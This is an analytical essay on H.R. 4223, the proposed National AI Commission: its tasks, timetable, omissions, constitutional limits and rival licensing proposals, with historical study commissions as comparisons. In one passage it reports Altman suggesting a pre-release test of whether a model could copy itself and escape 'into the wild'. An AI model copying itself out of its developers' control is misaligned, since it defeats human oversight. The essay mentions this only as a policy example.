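The review was also meant to find existing measures worth keeping. Mintz reported that Lieu, speaking at Georgetown, gave NIST's AI Risk Management Framework as an example. Lieu said that if experts thought the framework was good, Congress could try to make parts of it "more mandatory" instead of starting again.

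The second task was to recommend "any governmental structures that may be needed" to oversee and regulate AI. That could have meant a new agency, a small office to coordinate existing regulators, or more staff and legal power for those regulators. Lieu and Buck told the Georgetown audience that they had deliberately left this open because there were several ways to enforce an AI law.

The bill would have specifically required the commission to consider whether any structure could feasibly oversee "powerful artificial intelligence systems with a general purpose" in a careful, evidence-based way. This is the only part of the bill that clearly concerns models like the one behind ChatGPT. The worst dangers Lieu was describing that summer would also fit here, since a chatbot that could help someone design a virus would be a general-purpose system.

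The clause does not define "powerful", though the definition would decide which companies the structure covered. A threshold based on the computing power used in training would cover different systems from one based on what a model can do in tests. The commission also had to study only whether such oversight was feasible, so it could have concluded that it was and left the design to others. The bill never mentions pandemics, nuclear weapons or loss of control, so members could have made these risks the center of the report or left them out, depending on how much they worried about them.

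### The risk tiers and the European model

The third task was to develop a "binding risk-based approach" that would sort AI applications into those with "unacceptable risks, high or limited risks, and minimal risks". Mintz noted that this approach mirrors the European Union's draft AI Act.

The European law has four tiers. It bans uses with unacceptable risk, such as scoring citizens on their social behavior. It allows high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, if the company meets requirements on testing, documentation and human oversight. Limited-risk uses mainly require openness, such as making sure a chatbot's users know they are dealing with a machine. Minimal-risk uses, such as spam filters, carry no new obligations.

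H.R. 4223 borrowed the names of the tiers but none of the duties or examples. It also left the number of tiers unclear by putting "high or limited" risks in one phrase. In Europe, a company must do a great deal of work before selling a high-risk product but may only need to add a notice to a limited-risk one.

The bill also did not specify who or what had to be at risk. The EU's AI law covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, but it excludes systems built solely for military or national security purposes, which the commission could have included. Lieu's main example of AI that could destroy the world was a system that launches nuclear weapons by itself. The commission could have put such a system in its highest risk tier, while the EU's tiers don't cover it.

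Sorting by application is a weakness of both schemes because a general-purpose model has no single application. The Europeans added separate rules for general-purpose models to address this. H.R. 4223 similarly put powerful general-purpose systems in the clause on government structures and kept the tiers for applications, but it called for binding rules only on applications and a feasibility study for the general-purpose systems.

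### The timetable

The bill gave each step a deadline. If the president had signed it on 1 January 2024, and everyone had met the deadlines but used all the time available, the commission would have run as follows:

| Step | Deadline in the bill | Date |
|---|---|---|
| All members appointed | 45 days after enactment | 15 February 2024 |
| First meeting | 60 days after enactment | 1 March 2024 |
| Interim report | 6 months after the last appointment | 15 August 2024 |
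| Final report | 6 months after the interim report | 15 February 2025 |
| Follow-up report | 1 year after the final report | 15 February 2026 |
| Commission closes | 30 days after the follow-up report | 17 March 2026 |

The interim report would have had to include proposals for any "urgent regulatory or enforcement actions", so Congress would not have needed to wait a year for advice on the most pressing dangers. The final report would have contained the full regulatory framework. The follow-up report would have covered adjustments and any developments since the final report.

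On these dates, the final report would have gone to a new Congress and a new president. The new Congress took office in January 2025, and the president took office on 20 January, less than four weeks before the report was due.

The dates also cast doubt on one of Lieu's arguments. He said at Georgetown that the commission would give the United States "time to assess" the European law and copy it if it turned out to be "really great". But the EU's bans on unacceptable uses did not apply until 2 February 2025, 13 days before the final report was due, and its rules for general-purpose models not until that August. The commission could have studied the law's text, but not its results. Even by the follow-up report, it would have had only a year of evidence on the bans and less on the other rules.

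The bill set the interim report's deadline at six months after "the appointment of all Members", so one empty seat would have delayed all three reports. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Bipartisan bill proposes blue-ribbon panel to address AI risks, regulations* (2023), a news summary on his website, instead counted from enactment, which would make the interim report due on 1 July.

If the last member had been appointed on 1 August 2024, for example, the interim report would have been due on 1 February 2025, the final report on 1 August 2025 and the follow-up a year after that. The bill had no penalty for missing the 45-day deadline. It gave the opposition leaders no separate deadline for sending their lists, and the president could not fill four of the seats without those lists. So any one of the five people making appointments could have delayed the reports indefinitely by doing nothing.

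This rule is defensible. Straus points out that when the deadline is a fixed date, every delay in setting up a commission shortens the time it has to work. Tying the deadline to appointments protects that time but makes the delivery date unpredictable. The drafters could have reduced the danger by counting from the date when a majority of members had been appointed, as some earlier laws had done for a commission's first meeting.

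The first deadline would have been tight even without delays. Straus estimates that appointing members, hiring staff and finding offices can take six months or more after the bill creating a commission becomes law. The interim report would have been due seven and a half months after enactment, which might have left about six weeks to prepare it.

### What the bill left out

H.R. 4223 did not give the commission subpoena power, so it could not have legally compelled companies to hand over documents or testify. Only federal agencies would have had to supply information on request, "in accordance with applicable law". If the commission could not get the documents or testimony it needed, it would have had to notify the relevant committees of Congress and "appropriate investigative authorities". This provision matches word for word a clause that Straus quotes from the 2008 law on the Commission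 on Wartime Contracting, which studied spending in Iraq and Afghanistan.

The omission was normal, because Congress had given subpoena power to only 12 of its commissions since 1989. But it would have mattered more for AI than for most subjects. A commission on veterans' benefits can get most of what it needs from the government, whereas the facts about how a large AI model was trained and what it did in safety tests are mostly held by the company that built it. Companies would probably have cooperated to some extent, if only to influence the report, but they would have decided what to show.

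The bill also did not mention hearings. Straus and Wolanin (2022), in *Information Access for Congressional Advisory Commissions*, found that nearly all commissions receive explicit authority to hold them. The AI commission could presumably have invited people to talk to it anyway, but nothing required it to meet in public or to publish its reports, which would have gone to Congress and the president. This is hard to reconcile with Lieu's argument at Georgetown that the commission would be a "transparent way" for the public and Congress to see the best ideas, in contrast to private meetings between lawmakers and experts. Someone would almost certainly have published the reports, but the discussions behind them could have stayed private.

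The bill also provided no money. It told the commission to appoint a staff director and other staff as needed, but did not specify who would pay them. Such bodies cost from several hundred thousand dollars to more than $10 million, according to Straus. The bill allowed the commission to borrow federal employees from other agencies. The commission could not easily have turned to private donors, including AI companies, because commissions generally may not accept gifts unless the law creating them permits it, and this bill did not.

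The lack of funding in H.R. 4223 is a smaller flaw than it looks. The Congressional Research Service's *Funding a Congressional Advisory Commission* (2026) explains that a law setting up a commission usually gives only guidance on funding, and a separate spending law provides the money. Congress could have funded the AI commission that way even though H.R. 4223 didn't mention it.

The AI commission's deadlines could still have started running before it had any money. The Afghanistan War Commission needed more than a year to get access to money that Congress had already approved, and it put off its first official meeting so that its deadlines would not start. The AI commission could not have done the same, because its deadlines ran from the last appointment. The only way to delay them would have been for a leader to leave a seat empty on purpose.

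Finally, Congress would not have had to vote on the recommendations, or even reply to them. Some laws provide for a vote through a "fast-track" procedure, which sets committee deadlines for considering a bill based on the commission's report, limits debate and amendments, and spares the bill the usual need for 60 votes in the Senate. Congress used such a procedure for commissions on closing military bases, where members agreed that some bases should close but each wanted to save the one at home.

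The commission's final report would have had no fast track through Congress, and the commission did not have to write its recommendations as a draft law. A member of Congress would have had to turn them into a bill, introduce it, and take it through the same committees where H.R. 4223 stalled. Lieu accepted this, saying of the recommendations, "We can adopt them, we can reject them, we can modify them."

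A fast track would have been hard to justify here anyway. Members who vote on a list of bases know roughly in advance what they are agreeing to. They would have needed much more trust to promise a quick vote, without amendments, on a system of AI regulation that nobody had yet designed, and requiring that promise would have made the bill harder to pass.

### Why the commission could not regulate

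The commission would have had no power over AI companies. Lieu could not constitutionally have given it that power without changing how its members were chosen.

Under the Appointments Clause of the Constitution, the president appoints "Officers of the United States" with the Senate's consent. Congress may let the president alone, the courts or the heads of departments appoint lower-ranking officers, but it may not appoint officers itself. The Congressional Research Service's *The Appointments Clause* explains that an officer is someone who holds a continuing position and exercises "significant authority" under federal law. The Supreme Court has counted both writing rules and enforcing them, the main things a regulator does, as significant authority.

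The closest precedent is *Buckley v. Valeo*, a 1976 Supreme Court case about the Federal Election Commission. The president, the Senate and the House each chose two of that commission's six members, and both chambers had to confirm all six. According to Justia's *Appointments and Congressional Regulation of Offices*, an annotated guide to the Appointments Clause, the Court unanimously found this arrangement unconstitutional. But it held that a commission appointed this way could still investigate and inform, because congressional committees do those things and Congress can delegate them.

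Congressional leaders would have chosen 12 of the AI commission's 20 members, and the Senate would have confirmed none of them. H.R. 4223 would have placed the commission in the legislative branch and given it only the kind of work that *Buckley* allows for members appointed this way. The commission could have examined agencies, gathered evidence and proposed rules, but it could not have issued rules, fined companies or ordered anyone to withdraw a model.

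The bill could therefore give each party ten seats only because the commission would have had no power. If Congress had later created an AI agency, it could not have simply put the commissioners in charge. The president would have had to nominate the agency's leaders, and the Senate would have had to confirm them. Congress might not even have been able to keep the opposition lists. Justia notes that it is "not at all clear" that Congress can make a president choose important officers from lists that other people have drawn up. Republicans who were reassured by controlling half the commission would have had no guarantee of similar control over the agency it recommended.

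### From "how" to "whether"

Lieu committed more firmly to an agency in his January essay. He wrote that his commission would advise on "how to structure a federal agency to regulate A.I.", which kinds of AI to regulate, and what standards to apply. He assumed the agency would be created and left the details to the experts. A news story from that month on his office's website described the plan as two bills, the first for the commission and the second to create the agency.

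The wording began to loosen within weeks. In an early 2023 newsletter to constituents, archived by Political Emails, Lieu described a commission "to study the creation of a federal agency to regulate AI", which could have concluded against creating one. By June the text no longer mentioned the agency. The bill referred to structures that "may be needed", and the announcement from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu referred to any new office or structure that "may be necessary".

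A commission on how to structure an agency would have had to produce a plan for one, even if some of its members disliked the idea. Under H.R. 4223, the members could instead have met every requirement by concluding that existing regulators were good enough and recommending a few more staff for each. Even if they had favored an agency, the bill did not require them to work out its powers, budget or place in the government. Congress could have waited a year for the final report and then had the same argument about whether to create an agency, still without a design for one.

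The bill largely kept the other two parts of Lieu's promise. The risk tiers covered which kinds of AI to regulate, and the "comprehensive, binding regulatory framework" in the final report covered the standards. The bill assumed that binding regulation would come but left open who would enforce it. It reduced the agency question to a study of whether anyone could oversee powerful general-purpose systems, a much narrower job than the one Lieu had in mind in January.

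For someone who thought the case for an agency was already settled, the softer wording conceded the main point before the experts had met. But Lieu himself was unsure by September, and a commission ordered to design an agency could not have told him whether the country needed one. The commission in H.R. 4223 could have, although its members were also free to avoid the question.

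## Why ask for a commission before an agency?

Lieu gave two main reasons for starting with a commission. In January 2023 he argued that Congress would not vote for an AI agency. By June he was mostly arguing that Congress did not yet know enough to regulate AI. The first reason alone would make the commission a compromise for people who already knew what they wanted, but the second would justify a commission even if Congress had enough votes to create an agency.

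### An agency "would not pass Congress"

Lieu wrote in his essay that Congress would not approve a move from "virtually zero regulation" to "an entire federal agency", so the work had to "proceed in steps". He gave no vote count and named no opponents.

For a few weeks that spring he looked too pessimistic. On 16 May a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on rules for AI. Pillsbury, a law firm, listed three Democrats (Dick Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker) and one Republican (Lindsey Graham) among the senators who supported a new AI agency there. Welch said "we absolutely have to have an agency", according to a rush transcript (Hendrix, 2023). But Fortune (2023) reported that day that there was "no immediate sign" Congress would write sweeping AI rules, and the handful of senators who backed an agency was far short of the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster.

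Senators introduced two bills that year to create a technology regulator. Michael Bennet of Colorado and Welch, both Democrats, introduced one in May. Graham and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the other in July. LegiScan's pages on the *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023* (2023) and the *Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023* (2023) show no action on either bill after the Senate sent it to committee.

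Those results fit Lieu's prediction, although most bills fail whatever members think of them. He was probably right that an agency bill could not pass, but his step-by-step approach also depended on Congress creating the commission first, and that bill failed too.

He also did not explain how a report would win the missing votes. It might have persuaded members who hesitated because they did not understand AI. Members who disliked new regulators on principle would have been harder to persuade, though a report with Republican appointees' names on it could have given a few of them political cover.

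### "I'm not sure we could even define it"

Two days after introducing the bill, Lieu told the Georgetown audience that if Congress tried to regulate AI right away, "I'm not sure we could even define it", according to Mintz. In the announcement from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the sponsors' statements all focused on what Congress needed to learn. Lieu said members of Congress had to "be humble" about how much they did not know, Schatz wanted "a better understanding", and Eshoo called the bill a first step toward learning how to regulate AI. None of them said that a proposal for an agency would be voted down.

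John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, had expressed the same worry more bluntly at the May hearing. He asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI, and that this might not stop them from "plunging in with enthusiasm" and damaging the technology.

Congress's lack of expertise is an awkward argument for delaying an agency, though, because it was one of Lieu's reasons for wanting one. Members can set up an office of drug-testing experts without knowing how to test a drug themselves, but they need to know what the office should cover, what powers it needs and whether an existing regulator could do the job. The case for a commission is strongest on those questions, which H.R. 4223 assigned to it.

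Congress also had somewhat more guidance on definitions than Lieu's remark suggests. At the May hearing, Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked Sam Altman of OpenAI what an AI law should cover. Altman said the easier option was to set a threshold for the computing power that goes into a model, though the government would have to change it as developers found more efficient methods. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents.

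Neither was a finished legal definition, and Altman ran a company that the law would have covered. Still, they gave Congress a starting point for the most powerful systems. Lieu's remark is more convincing when applied to AI as a whole, including its use in toasters.

### Reasons in public, and Buck's long view

Lieu also wanted a public record of the experts' thinking. He said in the announcement that the commission would give policymakers and the public "the basis and reasoning for the recommendations" and the information behind them. This is a good argument for a commission over private briefings, but not over an agency, which also has to explain its rules and answer public comments on them.

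The Senate had its own plan for consulting experts. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, announced a series of forums on AI the day after Lieu introduced his bill. When someone at Georgetown asked whether this hurt the bill's chances, Lieu replied that Schumer had not introduced any legislation and that his plan "sounds like a commission to me".

Buck viewed the timing differently from Lieu. He told Fox News that Congress was "behind now" on AI, but he also thought Congress was supposed to be slow, since nobody should want national laws to pass overnight. He wanted Congress to pass the commission bill quickly and then take its time over the members and their ideas.

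Buck also complained that Congress had not returned to its first decisions about the internet every year to improve them. He wanted the commission to last long enough to see the results of new laws and regulations, but under the bill it would have closed soon after its third report, possibly before Congress had passed any law. Buck was describing work for a permanent body, though he did not call for one.

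### Did the endorsers agree on anything?

Lieu's office published ten endorsements with the bill, and only three mentioned a new authority or agency. The Future of Life Institute wanted a central authority over advanced AI, which was more than the bill would have created. Lisa Gilbert of Public Citizen and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who often criticizes the AI industry, described a new agency as a possibility.

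Marcus and Public Citizen also spoke in favor of a new agency. Five weeks before the endorsement, Marcus told the Senate hearing that the country probably needed a "cabinet level organization" for AI. Public Citizen endorsed the Warren–Graham bill for a technology regulator five weeks after the endorsement, and Gilbert said the group was "thrilled" by it, according to Senator Elizabeth Warren's office in *Warren, Graham Unveil Bipartisan Bill to Rein in Big Tech* (2023). They evidently saw the commission as a step toward an agency, or as worth having in the meantime.

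The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), by contrast, wanted understanding to come before any talk of regulation. Its president, Jason Oxman, and Marcus both supported the 20-member commission, but they had different members in mind. Oxman was pleased that the bill would bring the technology industry "to the table", while Marcus valued the commission's independence and thought it needed scientists and civil society groups to avoid rules that would "excessively favor incumbents".

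Six of the ten endorsers asked for speed, using words such as "urgent", "promptly" and "expeditiously". ITI did not. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, wrote that Congress needed to act on AI "today", and that the commission could meanwhile work on strategies for the next decade.

The group agreed that AI should be studied and that people outside government should help decide how to handle it. Most also assumed that some regulation or "guardrails" would follow, but ITI did not commit itself to any. They did not agree on an agency. ITI might well have opposed a commission proposal for an agency with the power to license AI models, and a report that left everything to existing regulators would have disappointed the Future of Life Institute. Michael Karanicolas of UCLA, another endorser, wrote that "the real test will come with the Commission's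 findings".

### The regulators that others proposed

Several people in 2023 wanted to skip the commission. At the May hearing, Altman proposed an agency that would license AI development above a certain capability level and could revoke those licenses. A model would have to pass specific safety tests before release, and independent experts would audit the results. One of his examples was a test for a loss-of-control risk, whether a model could copy itself and escape "into the wild".

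Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, pointed out that Congress did not need a licensing agency to make companies label AI-generated pictures. Altman agreed, but he wanted licensing for much more powerful future systems, as companies moved toward "artificial general intelligence", a loose term for AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. He was not sure how long that would take.

Marcus wanted tighter controls sooner. He proposed a safety review like the FDA's before a company could release an AI system to about 100 million people. An agency would then monitor the system and could order the company to withdraw it.

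Bennet and Welch started with social media. Their bill would have created a five-member Federal Digital Platform Commission with power to investigate companies, write rules and impose fines, according to *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023* (2024), a summary from Senator Michael Bennet's office. The commission could have named some platforms "systemically important" and set stricter rules for them. A council of technical experts and people from industry and civil society would have proposed standards for it to consider.

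Bennet had introduced the bill in the previous Congress and updated it for AI. Akin's *Reintroduction of the Digital Platform Commission Act* (2023), a law firm's summary, reported that the new version required certain platforms to conduct audits and publish assessments of the harm their algorithms might do. The bill's text, published by the U.S. Congress, defines an "algorithmic process" to include the use of AI to generate content. Bennet argued for the bill on the Senate floor the day after Lieu introduced his own, according to *On Senate Floor, Bennet Makes the Case for a New Federal Body* (2023), an announcement from Bennet's office.

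Warren and Graham's 158-page bill also targeted large technology companies. According to Lenhart (2023), in *Senators Propose a Licensing Agency For AI and Other Digital Things*, a platform that passed certain thresholds for users and sales would need a license, and its top executives would have to certify each year that it was following the rules. The new commission could revoke the license for "repeated, egregious, and illegal misconduct" that the company had not corrected.

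Lenhart thought the bill's definition of a platform would probably cover AI chatbots, because the definition included services that answer users' queries with large amounts of information. But only the largest platforms would have needed a license. Smaller for-profit AI companies would have had to follow the bill's privacy rules, which included a duty not to design services likely to injure people. The bill was unclear about nonprofits, which develop some open-source AI.

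Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, led the subcommittee that held the May hearing. In September they published a legislative framework, reproduced in AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*. An independent oversight body would have licensed companies that develop advanced general-purpose models such as GPT-4. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, the body could have audited companies that applied for a license, and people harmed by AI could have sued. The legal blog Inside Privacy (2023) reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of 2023.

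The table compares these bodies with Lieu's commission.

| Proposal | Companies covered | What the body could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's agency | Developers of AI above a set level of capability | Grant and revoke licenses, enforce safety standards |
| Bennet–Welch commission | Digital platforms, with stricter rules for the most important | Write rules, investigate, impose fines |
| Warren–Graham commission | Mainly the largest online platforms | License platforms, revoke licenses, enforce competition and privacy rules |
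| Blumenthal–Hawley oversight body | Developers of advanced general-purpose models, among others | License and audit companies |
| National AI Commission (H.R. 4223) | None | Review federal agencies, recommend rules and structures |

These proposals were meant to solve different problems. Bennet, Welch, Warren and Graham mostly wanted to control companies that had become too powerful, while Altman and the Blumenthal–Hawley framework focused on powerful AI models. Suppose a small company had built a model that could help someone make a virus. Altman's agency would have required a license because of what the model could do, but under the Warren–Graham bill the company would have been too small to need one.

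This partly supports Lieu's argument about knowledge, since even the people who were ready for an agency had not agreed on what it should regulate. But they did not think they needed a commission to settle that. After Schumer's first forum, Bennet (2023) wrote to him that the moment "requires a new federal agency". In January 2024 all four sponsors of the two platform bills made the same request to Schumer, according to Senator Peter Welch's office in *Sen. Welch Joins Sens. Bennet, Graham and Warren in Urging Congressional Leadership* (2024). "Piecemeal efforts to regulate technology have failed," they wrote in the letter, as quoted by The Hill. Lieu had made much the same argument against passing a separate law for each use of AI.

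### Would existing law be enough?

Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, was the one witness at the May hearing who argued against a new agency. IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI and put the strictest rules on the riskiest. She said existing regulators had already made clear that they could act in their own fields, and that waiting for a new agency could slow them down. A company that relied on an AI tool and discriminated in lending or hiring was already responsible.

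Thierer made a broader version of this argument to a House subcommittee in 2025. In *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership*, he listed the laws that already apply to harm from AI, including those on civil rights, deceptive business practices, defective products and product recalls. He also cited an April 2023 statement in which the heads of four federal enforcement agencies said their authority covered automated systems. He was arguing for a pause on state AI laws, not against Lieu's agency, but a new regulator would have little to do if existing law is enough.

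Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, told Montgomery that the existing regulators were "under-resourced" and lacked many of the legal powers they needed. Senator Michael Bennet's office said the same about staff at the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, adding that both agencies had to cover the whole economy and tended to act after the damage was done. Marcus said that the current laws long predated modern AI and left gaps. For example, they might deal with one false statement but not with a foreign government that produces billions of them.

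These are good reasons to think existing regulators fell short in 2023, but weaker reasons to create a new agency, because Congress could have given the existing ones more staff and power. Marcus had a better argument for a single new body. He said there were too many risks and too much to keep up with for agencies that each did "their own thing", and that somebody needed to work on AI full time.

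Montgomery softened her position later in the hearing. Booker asked whether she could imagine a need for a specialized agency alongside the existing regulators, and she answered, "Oh, absolutely." Lieu's commission would have been well placed to settle this dispute, because its first job was to find out what the existing agencies could do.

### Would the industry capture it?

Hawley objected that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", which economists call regulatory capture. He said this had been the American experience for a hundred years. As an alternative, he suggested that Congress give anyone harmed by AI a clear right to take the company to court, asking Altman, "Why don't we just let people sue you?"

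Altman's enthusiasm for licensing made the worry about regulatory capture easier to believe. Durbin could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". Getting a license takes money and time, which OpenAI could spare but a new competitor might not. Marcus also named capture as a danger, saying an agency could look busy, achieve nothing and burden companies so heavily that "only the big players can do it".

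Marcus still wanted the agency and thought lawsuits, which can take a decade or more, would be too slow. Hawley answered that the threat alone was powerful, and asked how IBM would like to face a claim for $100 billion. Hawley has a point about harms with an identifiable victim and a solvent defendant, but the threat is less useful against a disaster that would bankrupt the company long before it had compensated everyone.

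Supporters of licensing tried to protect small companies by exempting them. Altman wanted regulation to focus on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies, with lighter rules for startups and open-source developers. Lenhart thought the Warren–Graham bill dealt with the competition problem by licensing only dominant platforms, though she had not decided whether to support licensing.

Exemptions help competitors, but they don't stop the largest companies from influencing the agency. Blumenthal, a former prosecutor and state attorney general, thought the agency's ability to resist that influence depended on its resources. He told the witnesses that Congress could create ten new agencies, but without enough money and scientific expertise, "you guys will run circles around 'em". Providing that expertise would be expensive, since the agency would have to compete with AI companies for scientists.

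Hawley's September framework with Blumenthal included both an oversight body and the right to sue. He may still have worried about capture, since lawsuits let the public hold companies to account even if the regulator becomes too friendly with them. For anyone who shares that worry, Lieu's commission was hardly safer than an agency, because people from industry could have filled half its seats.

### Would it slow down innovation?

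Thierer argued that American technology companies succeeded because Congress left the internet alone in the 1990s. He told the House subcommittee that by 2022 the digital economy had an annual output of more than $4 trillion and supported 8.9 million jobs. Europe, he said, had "decimated" its own technology sector with heavy regulation. He feared that similar rules in America would discourage someone starting a company in a dorm room and help China take the lead.

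His figures show that the American industry grew very large, but not how much of that growth came from light regulation rather than from America's investors, universities and enormous home market. They also leave out the harms. Durbin described the same hands-off policy at the May hearing, discussing Section 230, the law that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. He said Congress had wanted to give a new industry "breathing space", and he was unhappy with the result, which included child exploitation and online drug sales.

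Booker compared AI with cars, which are still plentiful in America even though several federal agencies regulate them. He noted that most industries resist even reasonable rules, and gave seat belts as an example.

Much of Thierer's testimony was about state laws. State lawmakers had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in less than five months, and he worried about companies facing hundreds of conflicting definitions and requirements. This burden is real, but it is also a reason for one set of national rules, which a federal agency could write. Thierer accepted that Congress could add rules within a national framework, though he wanted far fewer than Lieu did.

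Altman told Welch in 2023 that he agreed an agency could slow American companies down and let China move ahead, but he still supported one. The risk depends heavily on the agency's design. An agency that had to approve every AI product would regulate a founder working from a dorm room, but one that licensed only a few of the most capable models would not.

### Was the commission a way to put things off?

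The obvious complaint about a commission is that it lets Congress look busy while it does nothing. H.R. 4223 contained two answers to this.

The bill to create the commission opened by stating that lawmakers could keep passing AI laws while the commission worked. They could have done that anyway, so the statement's use was political. Members could have quoted it to colleagues who wanted to wait for the experts.

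Some of the commission bill's supporters wanted to wait. Buck wanted expert advice before the government acted, and ITI wanted AI to be understood before it was regulated. A committee chair who didn't want to vote on an AI bill could have cited either argument to justify delay.

The other, more useful answer was the interim report, with its proposals for urgent action. The commission could have recommended that an existing agency enforce a current law or write a rule under it, which the agency could have done without waiting for Congress. A new power, such as licensing AI models, would still have required a new law.

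The bill allows about seven and a half months for that report, which is fairly quick for a commission. A 2026 bill for a commission on AI and the economy allows seven months for its first report, according to MeriTalk (2026). Seven and a half months is slow for anything urgent, but Congress was not going to act faster in 2023.

Whether the commission would have delayed an agency depends on which of Lieu's two arguments was right. If an agency had no chance of passing, the commission would not have delayed one. If Congress had the votes but lacked the knowledge, the sponsors would have been accepting a year or more without a regulator in exchange for a better one. Lieu made the first argument in January and the second in June, so the complaint about delay has little force against his original plan and more against his later case.

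Congress could also have lost interest once it had created the commission, and nothing in the bill would have prevented that. Buck himself hoped Congress would not "walk away and say, 'We did it'".

Support for an agency could also fade while Congress waited for the commission's report. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked senators for a licensing agency. Two years later, he returned to Congress and asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025). Even if Lieu's bill had become law at the start of 2024, the commission's final report might have reached Congress only three months before Altman's second appearance.

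## Do study commissions lead to new agencies?

Lieu hoped that a report from experts would persuade Congress to create a regulator it would not have created on its own. The one good precedent is a study commission on product safety that reported in 1970. Two years later, Congress created the agency it had recommended. Other commissions have led to new government bodies, but mostly after a disaster, and those bodies mainly coordinate federal agencies rather than regulate companies.

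The table lists five commissions, all of which could only give advice.

| Commission | From founding law to final report | Main recommendations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Commission on Product Safety | November 1967 to June 1970 | One broad safety law and an independent regulator | Congress created the regulator in 1972 |
| Privacy Protection Study Commission | December 1974 to July 1977 | Stronger privacy laws and a permanent privacy body | Congress did not enact them |
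| 9/11 Commission | November 2002 to July 2004 | A director of national intelligence and a counterterrorism center | Congress created both in December 2004 |
| Cyberspace Solarium Commission | August 2018 to March 2020 | A national cyber director and more than 80 other steps | Congress enacted 25 of them in the next defense bill |
| National Security Commission on AI | August 2018 to March 2021 | Much more federal spending on AI research and talent | Congress adopted some of them, but created no AI regulator |

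### How product safety got a regulator

Before 1972 Congress regulated dangerous household goods a few at a time. *Regulation by the numbers* (Kelman 1974) lists separate laws on flammable fabrics, refrigerator doors, household poisons and toys, which various agencies enforced. Half a century later, Lieu described much the same problem with AI, arguing that Congress could not pass a law for each use.

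Congress set up the National Commission on Product Safety in 1967 through *Public Law 90-146*, on the principle that consumers had a right to protection from "unreasonable risk of bodily harm". According to *Governing Safety*, a paper on the Business History Conference's website, the commission studied the hazards of everyday products and how well existing laws and voluntary standards protected people from them. It held 22 days of hearings, many of them about whether companies and private standards bodies could keep products safe without federal rules. The same question now applies to AI companies' voluntary commitments.

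The commission published its *Final report presented to the President and Congress* (1970) that June. At a U.S. Senate hearing on the report, Senator Frank Moss, a Utah Democrat, repeated its main figures: accidents involving consumer products injured 20 million Americans a year, permanently disabled 110,000 and killed 30,000, at a cost of more than $5.5 billion. The commission wanted a single product safety law and an independent agency to administer it. Congress created the Consumer Product Safety Commission in 1972 and gave it authority over what Kelman called "virtually every consumer product in use".

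The study commission was only partly responsible for the new agency. Most of the earlier product laws dated from what Kelman called the "consumerist boom" of the late 1960s, so the commission was recommending more of what Congress already favored. It also had figures on injuries that had already happened, since hospitals record cases such as children swallowing household poisons. The pandemics and nuclear launches that Lieu feared have not happened and may never happen, so an AI commission would have to argue from experiments and expert judgment, which are easier to dismiss.

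Moss said he had worked with the product safety commission on the Child Protection and Toy Safety Act of 1969, which became law the year before the commission's final report. This supports the claim in H.R. 4223 that Congress could keep passing laws while a commission did its work.

### A study in place of a privacy agency

The privacy commission is a less encouraging precedent. In 1974 the Senate and the House were working on different versions of what became the Privacy Act, which limits how federal agencies use personal records. The Senate bill would have set up a commission to oversee privacy. According to the Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Senate Report No. 93-1183* (1974), the commission would also have studied the large data banks of government and private organizations and recommended changes in the law. The House bill did not include an oversight body.

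The two chambers compromised by keeping the study and dropping the oversight body. The IT Law Wiki, a volunteer-written reference site, also describes the Privacy Protection Study Commission as a concession to those who had wanted a permanent agency. The commission therefore replaced a proposed permanent agency, though supporters of that agency might have gotten nothing without the compromise.

Congress asked the temporary Privacy Protection Study Commission to examine data banks and information systems in governments and private organizations, and to advise on whether to extend the Privacy Act's principles beyond federal agencies, according to the commission's own report. The commission could subpoena witnesses and documents, and it held extensive hearings. A 1976 bill raised its total budget from $1.5 million to $2 million and removed a yearly spending limit.

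*Privacy Protection*, a report for Congress (Relyea, 2007), calls the commission's 1977 report a "landmark" but finds that Congress had not enacted the recommendations. One of them was for an independent federal privacy body. Congress had created the commission to avoid setting up such a body, and it still did not want one when the commission recommended it after two and a half years.

The privacy case is the closest parallel to Lieu's plan. In both cases, supporters of a permanent body accepted a study because they lacked the votes to create one. Nothing in H.R. 4223 would have made Congress more willing to accept an agency in 2025 than it was to accept a privacy board in 1977.

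### The commissions before and after September 11

The 9/11 Commission shows that a commission can achieve much more after a disaster. Congress created it in November 2002, over a year after the attacks, with ten members, five from each party. It had subpoena power and, according to the Congressional Research Service, 80 full-time paid employees.

The 9/11 Commission found that intelligence agencies had missed the plot partly because they did not share information. It proposed a director of national intelligence to oversee them and a national center for counterterrorism. The political scientist Jordan Tama (2011) recounts in *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* that President George W. Bush and the leaders of the congressional intelligence committees opposed these changes at first, but public support for the report overcame their resistance. Congress passed both proposals within five months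 of the report.

Congress did not pass the 9/11 Commission's proposals intact. It denied the new national intelligence director meaningful control over budgets and staff after the Defense Department complained, according to *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16* (Holsti, Dahl and colleagues, 2012), a set of scholars' reviews of Tama's book on commissions. The idea of such a director was already at least 33 years old, but the commission added the unanimous support of its five Republicans and five Democrats. Lieu needed similar support for an AI agency.

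An earlier commission had even less success at first. In January 2001 a panel led by former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman warned of a direct attack on American citizens at home within 25 years and proposed a homeland security agency. Few journalists covered the report, and Bush and his vice president declined a briefing. After the September 11 attacks, Senator Joseph Lieberman called Hart and Rudman to testify and introduced a bill based on their proposal. The Department of Homeland Security opened with about 180,000 employees from 22 organizations. A congressional aide told Tama that the department wouldn't exist if the commission hadn't existed.

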